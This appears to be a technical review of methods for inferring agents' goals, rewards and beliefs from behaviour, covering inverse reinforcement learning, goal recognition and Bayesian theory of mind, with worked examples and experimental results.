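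For the student, the margin is c − l in both states. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule maximises 2(c − l) − λ(|c| + |l|). With λ below 2, it assigns 1 to the café and −1 to the library, and with λ above 2, it assigns zero to both. Nothing she did shows that she dislikes the library, so the −1 comes from the rule, not the evidence. Komanduru and Honorio describe the two criteria as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution.

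Requiring perfect optimality also causes problems. Suppose a second student always stays where she is, whether that is the café or the library. Her policy is optimal only if moving to the other place would never be better, so she must value the two equally. She may prefer the café but dislike moving, and a reward function that assigns values only to places cannot represent that dislike.

The observer also has to know the transition probabilities. If the observer estimates them from a sample, the inferred rewards may fail to make the behaviour optimal in the real environment. Komanduru and Honorio give a variant of the method with a guarantee against this. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states and quadruples if the margin between the observed actions and the alternatives halves.

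Most observers see only a few journeys, not a complete policy, and there are too many states to give each its own reward. Ng and Russell's third algorithm deals with both problems. It computes a state's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the procedure as a loop. The algorithm starts with a random policy and picks the weights that give the observed journeys the largest advantage in reward over that policy. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies for comparison, and picks new weights that set the observed journeys apart from every policy on the list.

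### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward function. In one example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which its usual action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain its behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir apply Bayes' rule, with reward functions as the hypotheses.

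The prior depends on the kind of problem. An observer who knows nothing can treat all rewards within some range as equally likely. If most states probably don't matter to the agent, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked prior centred on zero is better. If the agent is probably heading for a goal, the prior for each state can have one peak at low rewards and another at high ones, so that a few states stand out.

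For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann rule with long-run value in place of cost. Q*(s, a, R) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards, given the reward function R. The probability of the action is then:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β × Q*(s, a′, R))

They assume that the agent is trying to collect reward rather than explore, and that her policy does not change over time. The likelihood of a whole record is then the product of the likelihoods of its individual actions. Like most work on IRL, they also assume that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. Cooperative IRL drops this last assumption.

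Suppose three hypotheses about the first student have equal prior probability: she values only the café (1 and 0), only the library (0 and 1), or neither (0 and 0). Under the first, going to the café has a Q* of 9 and staying in the library 8.1. With β at 1, this difference of 0.9 gives the move to the café a probability of 71 per cent. The move has a probability of 29 per cent under the second hypothesis and 50 per cent under the third. After she makes the move, the three hypotheses have probabilities of 47, 19 and 33 per cent. If she then stays in the café for four more hours, the probabilities become 85, 1 and 15 per cent.

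Now she goes back to the library for an hour. Under Ng and Russell's condition, this would contradict every reward function that favours the café, but here it only lowers the probability of the first hypothesis from 85 to 75 per cent.

Ramachandran and Amir also show that if the agent's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's rule picks the most probable reward function under the sharply peaked prior. The rule's penalty for non-zero rewards therefore acts as a prior, much as a preference for the fewest plans is a crude prior on goals. They recommend using the average reward function instead, because the most probable one may be a poor summary when several very different ones are nearly as probable. They prove that someone acting for the agent loses the least expected reward by following the policy that is optimal for the average.

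With more than a handful of states, it is impossible to list every reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior. Their program, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function and proposes a small change to it. The program adopts the new version if it is more probable, and adopts it half of the time if it is half as probable. Over many steps, the time spent near each reward function becomes proportional to its posterior probability. Computing Q* takes the most time, because each proposal requires solving a whole planning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this work by storing the best policy for the current rewards. A small change usually leaves that policy optimal or nearly optimal, so a few corrections bring it up to date.

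In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's, and the policies it derived from them performed better. The observed agents were simulated and had realistic flaws. One had not finished learning, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In simulated adventure games, where an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states did better than priors that treated each state separately. None of these tests used human behaviour, and in the random environments the true rewards came from a simple distribution.

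The amount of computation required still influences which methods are used. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PolicyWalk in one of its environments and the newer ValueWalk in those where every state has its own random reward. ValueWalk samples mainly among Q-values and then converts them into rewards. This is faster because computing rewards from Q-values takes only a subtraction, while computing Q-values from rewards requires planning. The samples are used for active learning, in which the learner uses its uncertainty to decide which situation the expert should demonstrate next. That choice requires a well-calibrated posterior rather than a single best guess at the rewards. An earlier method replaced sampling with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, but its uncertainty estimates were too unreliable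 for active learning. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses variational inference, but models the uncertainty over optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from them.

### Maximum entropy over paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. A path has a total for each feature, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Its reward is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by a weight. If f(path) stands for the totals and θ for the weights, then:

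P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f(path)) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

The exponential formula above follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a learner whose average feature totals match the agent's earns as much reward as the agent, whatever the true weights are. But many distributions over paths have the same averages. The principle selects the most evenly spread of them, so that the model contains no preference beyond what the averages require.

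To find the weights, the observer maximises the average log-probability of the observed paths. Writing f̃ for their average feature totals, this is:

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of the first term is f̃. The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ exp(θ · f(path)) f(path) / Z(θ), which is the sum of the feature totals of all paths, each multiplied by its probability. This is the average that the model predicts. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is therefore:

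∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(path | θ) f(path)

If the agent drives more miles of coast road than the model predicts, the weight on coast road goes up, and if she drives fewer, it goes down. The process stops when the model's predictions match the observed driving.

For example, suppose a driver takes the coast road on 75 per cent of her trips, although the inland road is an hour faster, and the observer already knows that her reward for an hour of driving is −1. With a weight of zero on the coast, the model predicts that she will take the coast road 27 per cent of the time. The gradient is 0.75 − 0.27, or 0.48, so the weight must rise. The predicted and observed frequencies match at a weight of 2.1, so the coast is worth about two hours and six minutes of driving to her.

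A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination and compute, for each state, the summed weight of all paths from there to the destination. The probability of each action is its share of this sum. They then work forwards from the start, using these probabilities to calculate how often the agent is expected to visit each state. When every action has a certain outcome, the search for reward weights cannot get stuck at a local optimum. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets choices depend only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

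Ziebart and colleagues object to the action-based likelihood in Bayesian IRL because it makes the probability of a route depend on where the roads fork. Suppose two roads lead from A to B and one of them later splits in two, giving three routes with equal reward. The action-based model gives the undivided road 50 per cent and the other two routes 25 per cent each, while the path-based model gives each route a third. In the action-based model, the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

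However, equal shares are not always right. If two of the routes differ only in which side of a pond they pass, the path-based model predicts, without good reason, that two thirds of drivers will head towards the pond. The better model depends on whether drivers choose among complete routes or decide at each junction.

### The taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible transitions between them. Twenty-two features described the type of road, its speed, the number of lanes and the kind of turn at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of the roughly 13,000 recorded trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the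 rest and used the other 7,403 trips as a test, in which each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
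| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning builds on the idea that the observed behaviour should beat all alternatives by a clear margin, and it performs worse when drivers are inconsistent. All the methods that learn from drivers do better than assuming they take the fastest route, but that assumption already gets most of the distance right. The advantage of maximum entropy over the action-based model is statistically significant but small, at one or two percentage points. The gap is larger in the probabilities the models assign to the drivers' actual routes. The average log-probability was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for the action-based model, nearly a threefold difference in probability if the logarithms are natural.

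All 25 drivers share a single set of weights, so the model describes a typical driver who may not match any real one. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) offers a way to avoid this by sorting the observed journeys into groups with different reward functions and inferring the number of groups from the data. The evidence for this method so far comes from a simulated benchmark with known rewards, and the computation required grows with the number of journeys and the number of groups.

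The fitted weights also help with goal recognition. If a driver has gone from A to B and her destination is unknown, Bayes' rule gives:

P(destination | path so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination)

Each Z is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths between the two places, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's formula compares two optimal plans. If one route dominates each sum, the ratio depends on the cost from the present position minus the cost from the start, which is the score that Masters and Sardina use to rank airport gates. Here the path so far cancels out of the probabilities as well as the ranking, so any earlier wandering by the passenger makes no difference. The costs now come from drivers' behaviour, so a slow but popular route no longer counts as evidence against the destination it leads to.

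### Trade-offs and new surroundings

A reward function puts numbers on how much a traveller would pay to reach Sydney and what she would give up on the way, which a goal label such as "Sydney" leaves out. In the taxi study, drivers chose routes as if each additional road segment added 1.4 seconds beyond the time it took to drive, which helps to explain why they avoided routes made up of many short streets.

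An observer can also use these numbers to predict behaviour they have never seen. Suppose roadworks make the coast road two hours slower than the inland road instead of one. An observer who has only recorded that the driver takes the coast road on 75 per cent of trips has no basis for a new figure. With the earlier weight of 2.1, the model predicts that the driver will take it on 52 per cent of trips, or 29 per cent if it is three hours slower. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The taxi study relies on rewards being transferable, because every destination creates a different planning problem and a policy for reaching the airport is useless for reaching the stadium. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the weights are the same for all destinations, so every trip helps to predict every other.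 In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the same drivers, they claim that the model generalises to unseen situations.

However, the test trips came from the same city, drivers and weeks as the training trips, and Ramachandran and Amir listed as an open question how well an inferred reward function works when actions have different effects. It may fail because many reward functions fit the same behaviour but may predict different behaviour in other situations. For example, the café student could value the library at 0 or at −1. If the café closes and the only other place is a corridor worth −0.5 to her, she will stay in the library if she values it at 0, but stand in the corridor if she values the library at −1.

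### Goal recognition with learned policies

IRL is a technique that can help to solve the problem of goal recognition, although the two are sometimes presented as rivals. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) makes this distinction explicit. Goal recognition identifies a goal, whereas IRL uses demonstrations to produce a reward function, usually with a policy. GRAIL uses such demonstrations to learn one policy for each candidate goal, then picks the goal whose policy best matches a new, partly observed path.

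Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who has two equally fast routes to a grocery shop: north and then east, through a park, or east and then north. She always goes through the park. If she sets off east, an observer who assumes only that she is efficient cannot tell whether she is going to the shop or to work, which lies to the south-east. An observer who has seen her usual route to the shop knows that she is probably going to work.

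GRAIL has three versions. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated action in each state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second program can no longer distinguish the policy's paths from the demonstrations. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) is similar but also recovers a reward function. Elhadad and colleagues compared the three versions with GRAQL, a goal recogniser that learns from the task's rewards instead of from demonstrations. They used the F1 score, which combines missed goals and false alarms and reaches 1 for perfect recognition.

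In a grid version of the shop example, all three versions scored 1 after seeing 20 to 40 per cent of a path, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. That is a demanding test for GRAQL, because only GRAIL had seen the agent's habits. Other grid tests used agents that took shortest paths, and agents that made pointless turns before every move:

| Agent, number of goals, share of path seen | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
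|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, 2 goals, 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Shortest paths, 6 goals, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Pointless turns, 2 goals, 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Pointless turns, 6 goals, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

AIRL scored slightly below GAIL in all 18 combinations of agent, number of goals and share of the path seen, though the gaps are mostly within the variation between runs. It also took about 240 seconds to train for each goal, compared with 60 for GAIL and 5 for cloning. Recovering a reward function brought no benefit here, which is unsurprising because GRAIL uses only the learned policies, not AIRL's rewards, to assess a new path. The environment also stayed the same between training and test, so copying the agent's behaviour worked as well as learning what it valued. Elhadad and colleagues leave tests in changed environments,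 where a reward function should have an advantage, to future work.

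## Inferring beliefs and desires: Bayesian theory of mind

Plan recognition and inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that the agent knows her surroundings. Suppose a woman gets up from her desk, walks to a kitchen cupboard, opens it, finds it empty and goes back to work. Her walk makes little sense to an observer who considers only her goals. The obvious explanation is that she wanted a biscuit and thought there were some left. This explanation combines a desire with a false belief, and she would not have gone to the cupboard with only one of them.

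Psychologists call the ability to explain behaviour in this way theory of mind. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) defines it as our conception of other people's mental states and how these relate to the world and cause behaviour. The "theory" is everyday knowledge that most people never put into words. The Bayesian version expresses this knowledge as an agent model and uses Bayes' rule to infer mental states from actions.

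Observers may understand some actions without inferring beliefs. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) cites experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months watched simple shapes move around obstacles. The infants expected a shape to take the most efficient path to its goal even when the obstacles changed. They could infer the surroundings, the action or the goal from the other two. The psychologist György Gergely and his colleagues proposed that infants do this without attributing thoughts to the shape. Baker and colleagues first modelled this simpler scheme and tested the model on adults.

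### Goals that change on the way

In the first of their three experiments, Baker and colleagues showed sixteen adults short animations of "aliens", drawn as dots, moving through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. The maze had a wall in the middle, sometimes with a gap. Each animation paused before the alien reached its goal, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with four models, all of which use the Boltzmann rule. In the first model, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, it may change its goal after any step, and in the third, it may visit one other place on the way. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest step.

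The models differ most when an alien goes round the wall despite a gap that leads straight to B. Just past the wall, its latest step fits A and B equally well. Viewers still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien bound for B would have used the gap, which the rule of thumb does not account for. If the alien then turned towards B, viewers quickly switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability because of the earlier steps.

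In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien travel to a goal by one or more routes and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
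|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb's high score in the first column shows that most of the animations did little to distinguish the models. Nearly all of the rule's large errors came from the scenes with a gap in the wall. In the second experiment, the fixed-goal model and the model with a stop did badly because each gives a single answer for the whole path, whereas viewers thought the alien had changed its mind.

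The third experiment reverses the ranking of the models. A model with changing goals treats every detour as a change of goal, so it predicts more arbitrary changes next time. Viewers instead expected the alien to pass through the same spot again, as in the earlier experiment with the mouse and the cheese. Their confidence grew with the length of the detour and the number of times they saw it from different starting points.

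No single model matched the viewers best in every experiment, and Baker and colleagues fitted the parameters separately for each one. The best β for the best-matching model was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people also infer what kind of goal an agent has. In each experiment, the model that matched the viewers best also gave the animations the highest probability. This result fits their suggestion but doesn't test it directly, since nobody asked the viewers which kind of goal they thought the agent had.

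### From what the agent sees to what she does

None of these models can explain the walk to the cupboard, because they all assume that the agent's beliefs match the world. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption by using a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent does not see the whole state of the world and has to act on her beliefs about it.

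In the model, the agent perceives whatever lies in her line of sight, then uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs. She plans from the updated beliefs and picks an action by the Boltzmann rule, weighing her expected gain against a small penalty for each step. Her desires stay the same throughout the episode, though her beliefs can change as she moves.

The observer runs these steps in reverse. Write *s* for the situation, *x* for what the agent sees, b₀ and b₁ for her beliefs before and after she sees it, *d* for her desires and *a* for her action. For a single action, Bayes' rule gives:

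P(b₀, b₁, d, x, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | x, b₀) × P(x | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

From right to left, the factors are the prior, the probability of seeing *x* in that situation, the probability of the new beliefs given *x* and the old ones, and the probability of the action given those beliefs and desires. For a longer record, the observer repeats the calculation at every step. The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability to each combination of beliefs and desires, so it preserves the information that the woman at the cupboard either wanted biscuits and expected to find them or wanted something else and expected to find that.

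### What one detour reveals

Baker and colleagues illustrate the model with a hungry student on a campus where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots. When he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the Lebanese truck in the far spot. The Mexican truck hasn't come that day. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen viewers judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck.

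A simplified version shows where these judgments come from. Suppose his favourite truck is worth 12 to him, his second choice 6 and his third nothing, and that walking round the building subtracts 2 each way. He may rank the trucks in any of six orders, and he may be sure that the far spot holds the Mexican truck, sure that it holds the Lebanese truck, or sure that it is empty. That makes 18 combinations of desire and belief, all equally probable at the start. He first chooses between eating at the Korean truck and walking round the building. Once he has seen the Lebanese truck, he chooses between eating there and walking back. With β at 1, the probabilities change as follows.

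| Hypothesis | At the start | After he walks round | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Mexican best | 33% | 49% | 90% |
| Likes Lebanese best | 33% | 49% | under 1% |
| Likes Korean best | 33% | 2% | 10% |
| Expected the Mexican truck | 33% | 49% | 90% |
| Expected the Lebanese truck | 33% | 49% | 5% |
| Expected an empty spot | 33% | 2% | 5% |

In the last column, the probability that the student had expected the Mexican truck rises from 49 to 90 per cent when he turns back. It rises even though he has by then seen what is in the far spot, so his earlier expectation no longer affects what he does. This is because turning back shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, and a student with that preference had no good reason to walk round the building unless he hoped for Mexican.

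The inference depends on the student's beliefs and the effort of walking, which the agent model includes alongside his desires. If the observer assumes that the student knew which truck was there, Korean becomes the most likely favourite, at 66 per cent, and the walk looks like a mistake. If the observer assumes that walking takes no effort, Korean again comes first, at 60 per cent, because a student who likes Korean food best could walk round the building for no reason.

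Baker and colleagues tested both of these reduced models against viewers' ratings of many such scenes. They also tested a model without mental states, which converts movement towards or away from each spot directly into ratings. In a second experiment, viewers had to infer where the food carts were from the agent's actions. For example, if the far spot is hidden from the observer too, and the student walks round the building and doesn't come back, the observer can infer that there is a truck there and that he prefers it to the Korean one. The full model matched the viewers' judgments closely in both experiments, and the comparisons showed that each part of it contributed to the fit. The movement-based model was flexible, with 10 weights fitted to the ratings in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

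### Statements about beliefs

People also talk about beliefs in sentences more complicated than "he expected the Mexican truck". In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people a puzzle game in which a player tries to reach one of four gems. Locked doors block some of the gems, and the keys may be inside closed boxes. Only the player knows what is in each box. As the viewers watched, they picked the gems that the player was probably after and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1".

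The model starts with every combination of a gem and an arrangement of keys, and updates their probabilities after each move. A language model translates the English statement into a logical formula. The statement's probability is the total probability of the combinations in which the formula is true, much as a plan recogniser adds up the explanations that contain a goal. The model's probabilities correlated with the viewers' judgments at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A simpler model, in which the player always moves closer to the gem she wants, did much worse. It cannot explain why she would walk away from the gem to fetch a key.

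Ying and colleagues got their best fit, the correlation of 0.92, with an unusual prior that starts every statement at a probability of 1/2. If each box were equally likely to be empty, hold a red key or hold a blue one, the statement that there is a red or blue key in box 2 or box 3 would start at 8/9, since it is false only if both boxes are empty. With equal probabilities for all arrangements of keys, the correlation fell to 0.86. Starting at 1/2 amounts to rating how strongly the player's moves support a statement over its negation, and the viewers may have been doing that. But the rating scale may have encouraged them, because its midpoint was labelled "equally likely to be true or false".

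The experiment also doesn't test the hardest case, in which the agent has a false belief. The player always knows where the keys are, so her beliefs are always true, and a viewer who works out what is in the boxes has also worked out what she believes. The case of the student who expected a Mexican truck is a better test of whether people can distinguish what an agent believes from what is true.

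### Relationships as part of the surroundings

An agent's companions affect what she does as well. If two people at a food truck take bites from the same burrito, an observer who considers only their hunger and the effort involved will conclude that they both wanted a burrito. Most people would also conclude that the two are close. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extend the model to cover this by treating the pair as a single agent and adding a second cost:

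cost = effort + risk × (1 − intimacy)ᵏ

Risk measures how much an action exposes two people to each other, for instance through physical contact, regardless of who they are. Intimacy runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for the closest, and *k* sets how quickly the discomfort fades as intimacy grows.

Suppose *k* and β are both 1, sharing bites has a risk of 4, and the pair could instead fetch a knife, which takes an effort of 1 and carries no risk. A couple with intimacy 0.9 then share bites with probability 65 per cent, and colleagues with intimacy 0.1 do so with probability 7 per cent. Seeing two people share therefore favours the couple over the colleagues by more than nine to one. If the nearest knife is far enough away that fetching it takes an effort of 6, the probabilities rise to over 99 per cent for the couple and 92 per cent for the colleagues, so sharing the burrito is almost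 no evidence of closeness.

Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 people, who read short stories about everyday situations. Some used a pair's relationship and actions to infer how much the pair wanted something, while others used the pair's actions and desires to infer their relationship. A language model supplied the alternatives the pair might have considered. The researchers predicted the answers for each story by fitting the model to all the other stories, which is a harder test than fitting and checking it on the same ones. They report that the model captures people's inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships. However, the version they report was changed after the experiments to give more weight to alternatives relevant to the question the reader is answering.

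### Probable and satisfying explanations

All these models assume that people rank explanations by their posterior probability. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni tested a version of that assumption in *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*. In their main example, Alice, Bob and Carol are sitting in a row of chairs when Lori arrives for a meeting and picks a seat. Participants rated how satisfying they found 13 explanations, such as "Lori wanted to sit near Alice" or "Lori wanted to sit near Alice and far from Carol".

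Jern and colleagues expected two properties of an explanation to matter. Rational support is the probability of Lori's choice if the explanation is true, and it serves as the likelihood. Simplicity decreases with each additional person whose position Lori cares about, and it serves as the prior. Their main model multiplies the two and scales the results to add up to one, as Bayes' rule requires. They compared it with models that use only one of the properties, and later with a model that multiplies the two without scaling the results.

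Another experiment kept the person's tastes fixed and varied what he knew. Participants learned that someone who liked clowns, or disliked them, had booked a seat at a show with three stages. They then rated explanations that differed in where he believed the clown, the magician and the acrobat would perform. The table gives the correlations with the average ratings.

| Model | Lori's seat | Lori's seat, repeated | Show, likes clowns | Show, dislikes clowns |
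|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity only | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rational support only | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Both, as probabilities | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Both, without scaling | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The model based on Bayes' rule did worse than support alone in every column. One reason is that when Lori sat between Alice and Bob, participants gave a high rating to the explanation that she wanted to be near both. Under that explanation, several seats between the two would have suited her about equally well, so the probability that she would take any particular one is low. Participants seem to have considered whether her seat served her wishes and ignored the other seats that would have served them almost as well. A likelihood depends on those alternatives, which is why Ramírez and Geffner's method computes the cost of a plan that avoids the observed actions.

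The evidence on simplicity is mixed. In the meeting experiments, participants gave lower average ratings to explanations with superfluous reasons, but when Jern and colleagues reanalysed two such comparisons with a method better suited to rating scales, only one held up, and only in the repeat. In the show scenario, simplicity made no difference. Participants didn't mark down explanations that mentioned where the magician was, even though this is irrelevant to someone who likes clowns. Jern and colleagues suggest that readers fill in what a statement about knowledge leaves out. If told only that Jacob believed the clown would be on stage A, readers would assume he didn't know who would be on the other two, so every explanation would cover all three stages.

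Participants rated how satisfying the explanations were, and a satisfying explanation need not be a probable one. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for the poor fit. But they describe a 1984 study by Leddo, Abelson and Gross that asked about probability directly. One explanation of why John chose Dartmouth College was that he wanted a prestigious college. Another added that Dartmouth had a good course in his subject, and participants thought this longer explanation more probable. Two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone. They can better account for his choice, though, since there are many prestigious colleges and the second reason helps to explain why he chose this one. People may also have read the shorter explanation as claiming that prestige was his only reason, in which case their answer was not a mistake.

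### Agreement with people and accuracy

A correlation of 0.97 with viewers' ratings suggests that viewers expect agents to be roughly efficient and take the available routes into account. It cannot show that the viewers are right about the agents. The aliens in the 2009 study had no goals of their own, because the experimenters had drawn their paths. The correlations also use ratings averaged over all the viewers, so they may not describe how any one person reasons. A correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a model's probabilities could correlate highly with the ratings even if they were consistently too high or too low.

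In Baker's theory, observers expect others to behave more or less rationally, and they attribute the mental states that make the behaviour look most sensible. He calls this "explanation by rationalization" and is explicit that the theory doesn't require people to be rational. If someone acts on impulse, observers and the model may agree on a reason she never had. Other researchers have built models of agents who plan badly, but such a model fits human judgments better only if observers allow for the same planning errors.

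In their 2009 study, Baker and colleagues offer two reasons why people might assume that agents are rational. People may navigate almost optimally, in which case the assumption would work well in a maze but perhaps less well elsewhere. Or the assumption may be a useful simplification, like everyday ideas about how objects move, which are false as physics. They also leave open whether observers apply a general theory of rational action or use their own planning to work out what they would do if they had the other person's goals. Observers who rely on their own planning will tend to misread anyone who plans differently.

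To measure accuracy, an experimenter has to know the agent's aim independently, as Ramírez and Geffner did in their tests. Ying and colleagues' puzzle game also had right answers, and viewers earned a bonus for picking the correct gem, but the correlations of 0.93 and 0.92 compare the model with the viewers' answers, not with the correct ones.

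## The three methods compared on one example

One formula covers plan recognition, inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian theory of mind. Let *h* be a hypothesis about the agent, *o* what the observer has seen, and π a plan, meaning a complete sequence of actions. Then:

P(h | o) ∝ P(h) × Σ P(π | h), summed over every plan π that fits o

The observer adds up the probabilities, under the hypothesis, of all the plans that contain the observed actions, then multiplies the sum by the prior. Ramírez and Geffner write the likelihood of a goal as this sum. The formula follows from the rules of probability if the agent's aims affect what the observer sees only through her chosen plan.

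The hypothesis *h* is a goal or set of goals in plan recognition, a reward function in IRL, and a combination of desires and beliefs in Bayesian theory of mind. Methods also differ in how they assign P(π | h), the probability of each plan under a hypothesis, and in whether they sum over all the plans or take a shortcut. If the outcomes of actions are uncertain, π stands for a path the agent may end up taking, and its probability depends partly on chance.

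### A colleague turns left

Suppose a colleague gets up from her desk to fetch a drink, and the observer thinks coffee and tea equally likely. The coffee machine and the kettle are in different rooms, and she can reach them by these routes:

| Drink | Routes that start to the left | Routes that start to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | One, at a cost of 3 | One, at a cost of 4 |
| Tea | Three, at a cost of 4 each | One, at a cost of 3 |

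She turns left. This favours coffee, because the shortest route to coffee starts on the left and the shortest route to tea starts on the right. But most routes to tea also start on the left, which favours tea.

A plan library would list the routes as recipes. If each recipe for a goal is equally likely, as in the program by Geib and colleagues, she turns left with probability 1/2 if she wants coffee and 3/4 if she wants tea. Once she turns left, the probability that she wants coffee is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75), or 40 per cent.

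Ramírez and Geffner compare the lowest-cost plan that includes the left turn with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. The difference in cost is 3 − 4 = −1 for coffee and 4 − 3 = 1 for tea. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73 per cent, for coffee and 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 27 per cent, for tea. The likelihoods happen to add up to one, so with equal priors the probability of coffee is also 73 per cent.

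The maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues needs two candidate reward functions here, one for an agent who wants coffee and one for an agent who wants tea, both with the same walking costs. Each route gets a weight of exp(−cost). For coffee, the left turn again has a likelihood of 73 per cent, since there is one route on each side. For tea, the three routes on the left count separately:

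P(left | tea) = 3 exp(−4) / (3 exp(−4) + exp(−3)) = 52 per cent

The probability of coffee is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.52), or 58 per cent. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also recommends the model for inferring destinations.

| Method | Chance of left if coffee | Chance of left if tea | Coffee after she turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan library, equal recipes | 50% | 75% | 40% |
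| Cost difference, best plan on each side | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Maximum entropy, sum over routes | 73% | 52% | 58% |

### Why the answers differ

The library's answer depends on the number of routes but not their lengths, so the left turn counts as evidence for tea. The maximum entropy model gives the same answer if β is zero, when length makes no difference to the agent. As β rises, the short route to coffee gets more weight. The two drinks become equally probable when β is about 0.55, and above that the left turn is evidence for coffee. The gap between 40 and 58 per cent therefore comes from different assumptions about how much the colleague cares about the length of her walk.

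The gap between 58 and 73 per cent comes from the number of routes to tea. Ramírez and Geffner's formula compares one plan on each side, so it would give the same answer if there were thirty routes to tea on the left. They acknowledge that if a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observed actions, their formula gives those actions a probability of one half, although the agent should take them only one time in four. They regard the shortcut as reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more probable than higher-cost ones and either the best plan on each side is unique or the two sides differ in cost. With β at 5, the two methods nearly agree, giving 99 and 98 per cent for coffee.

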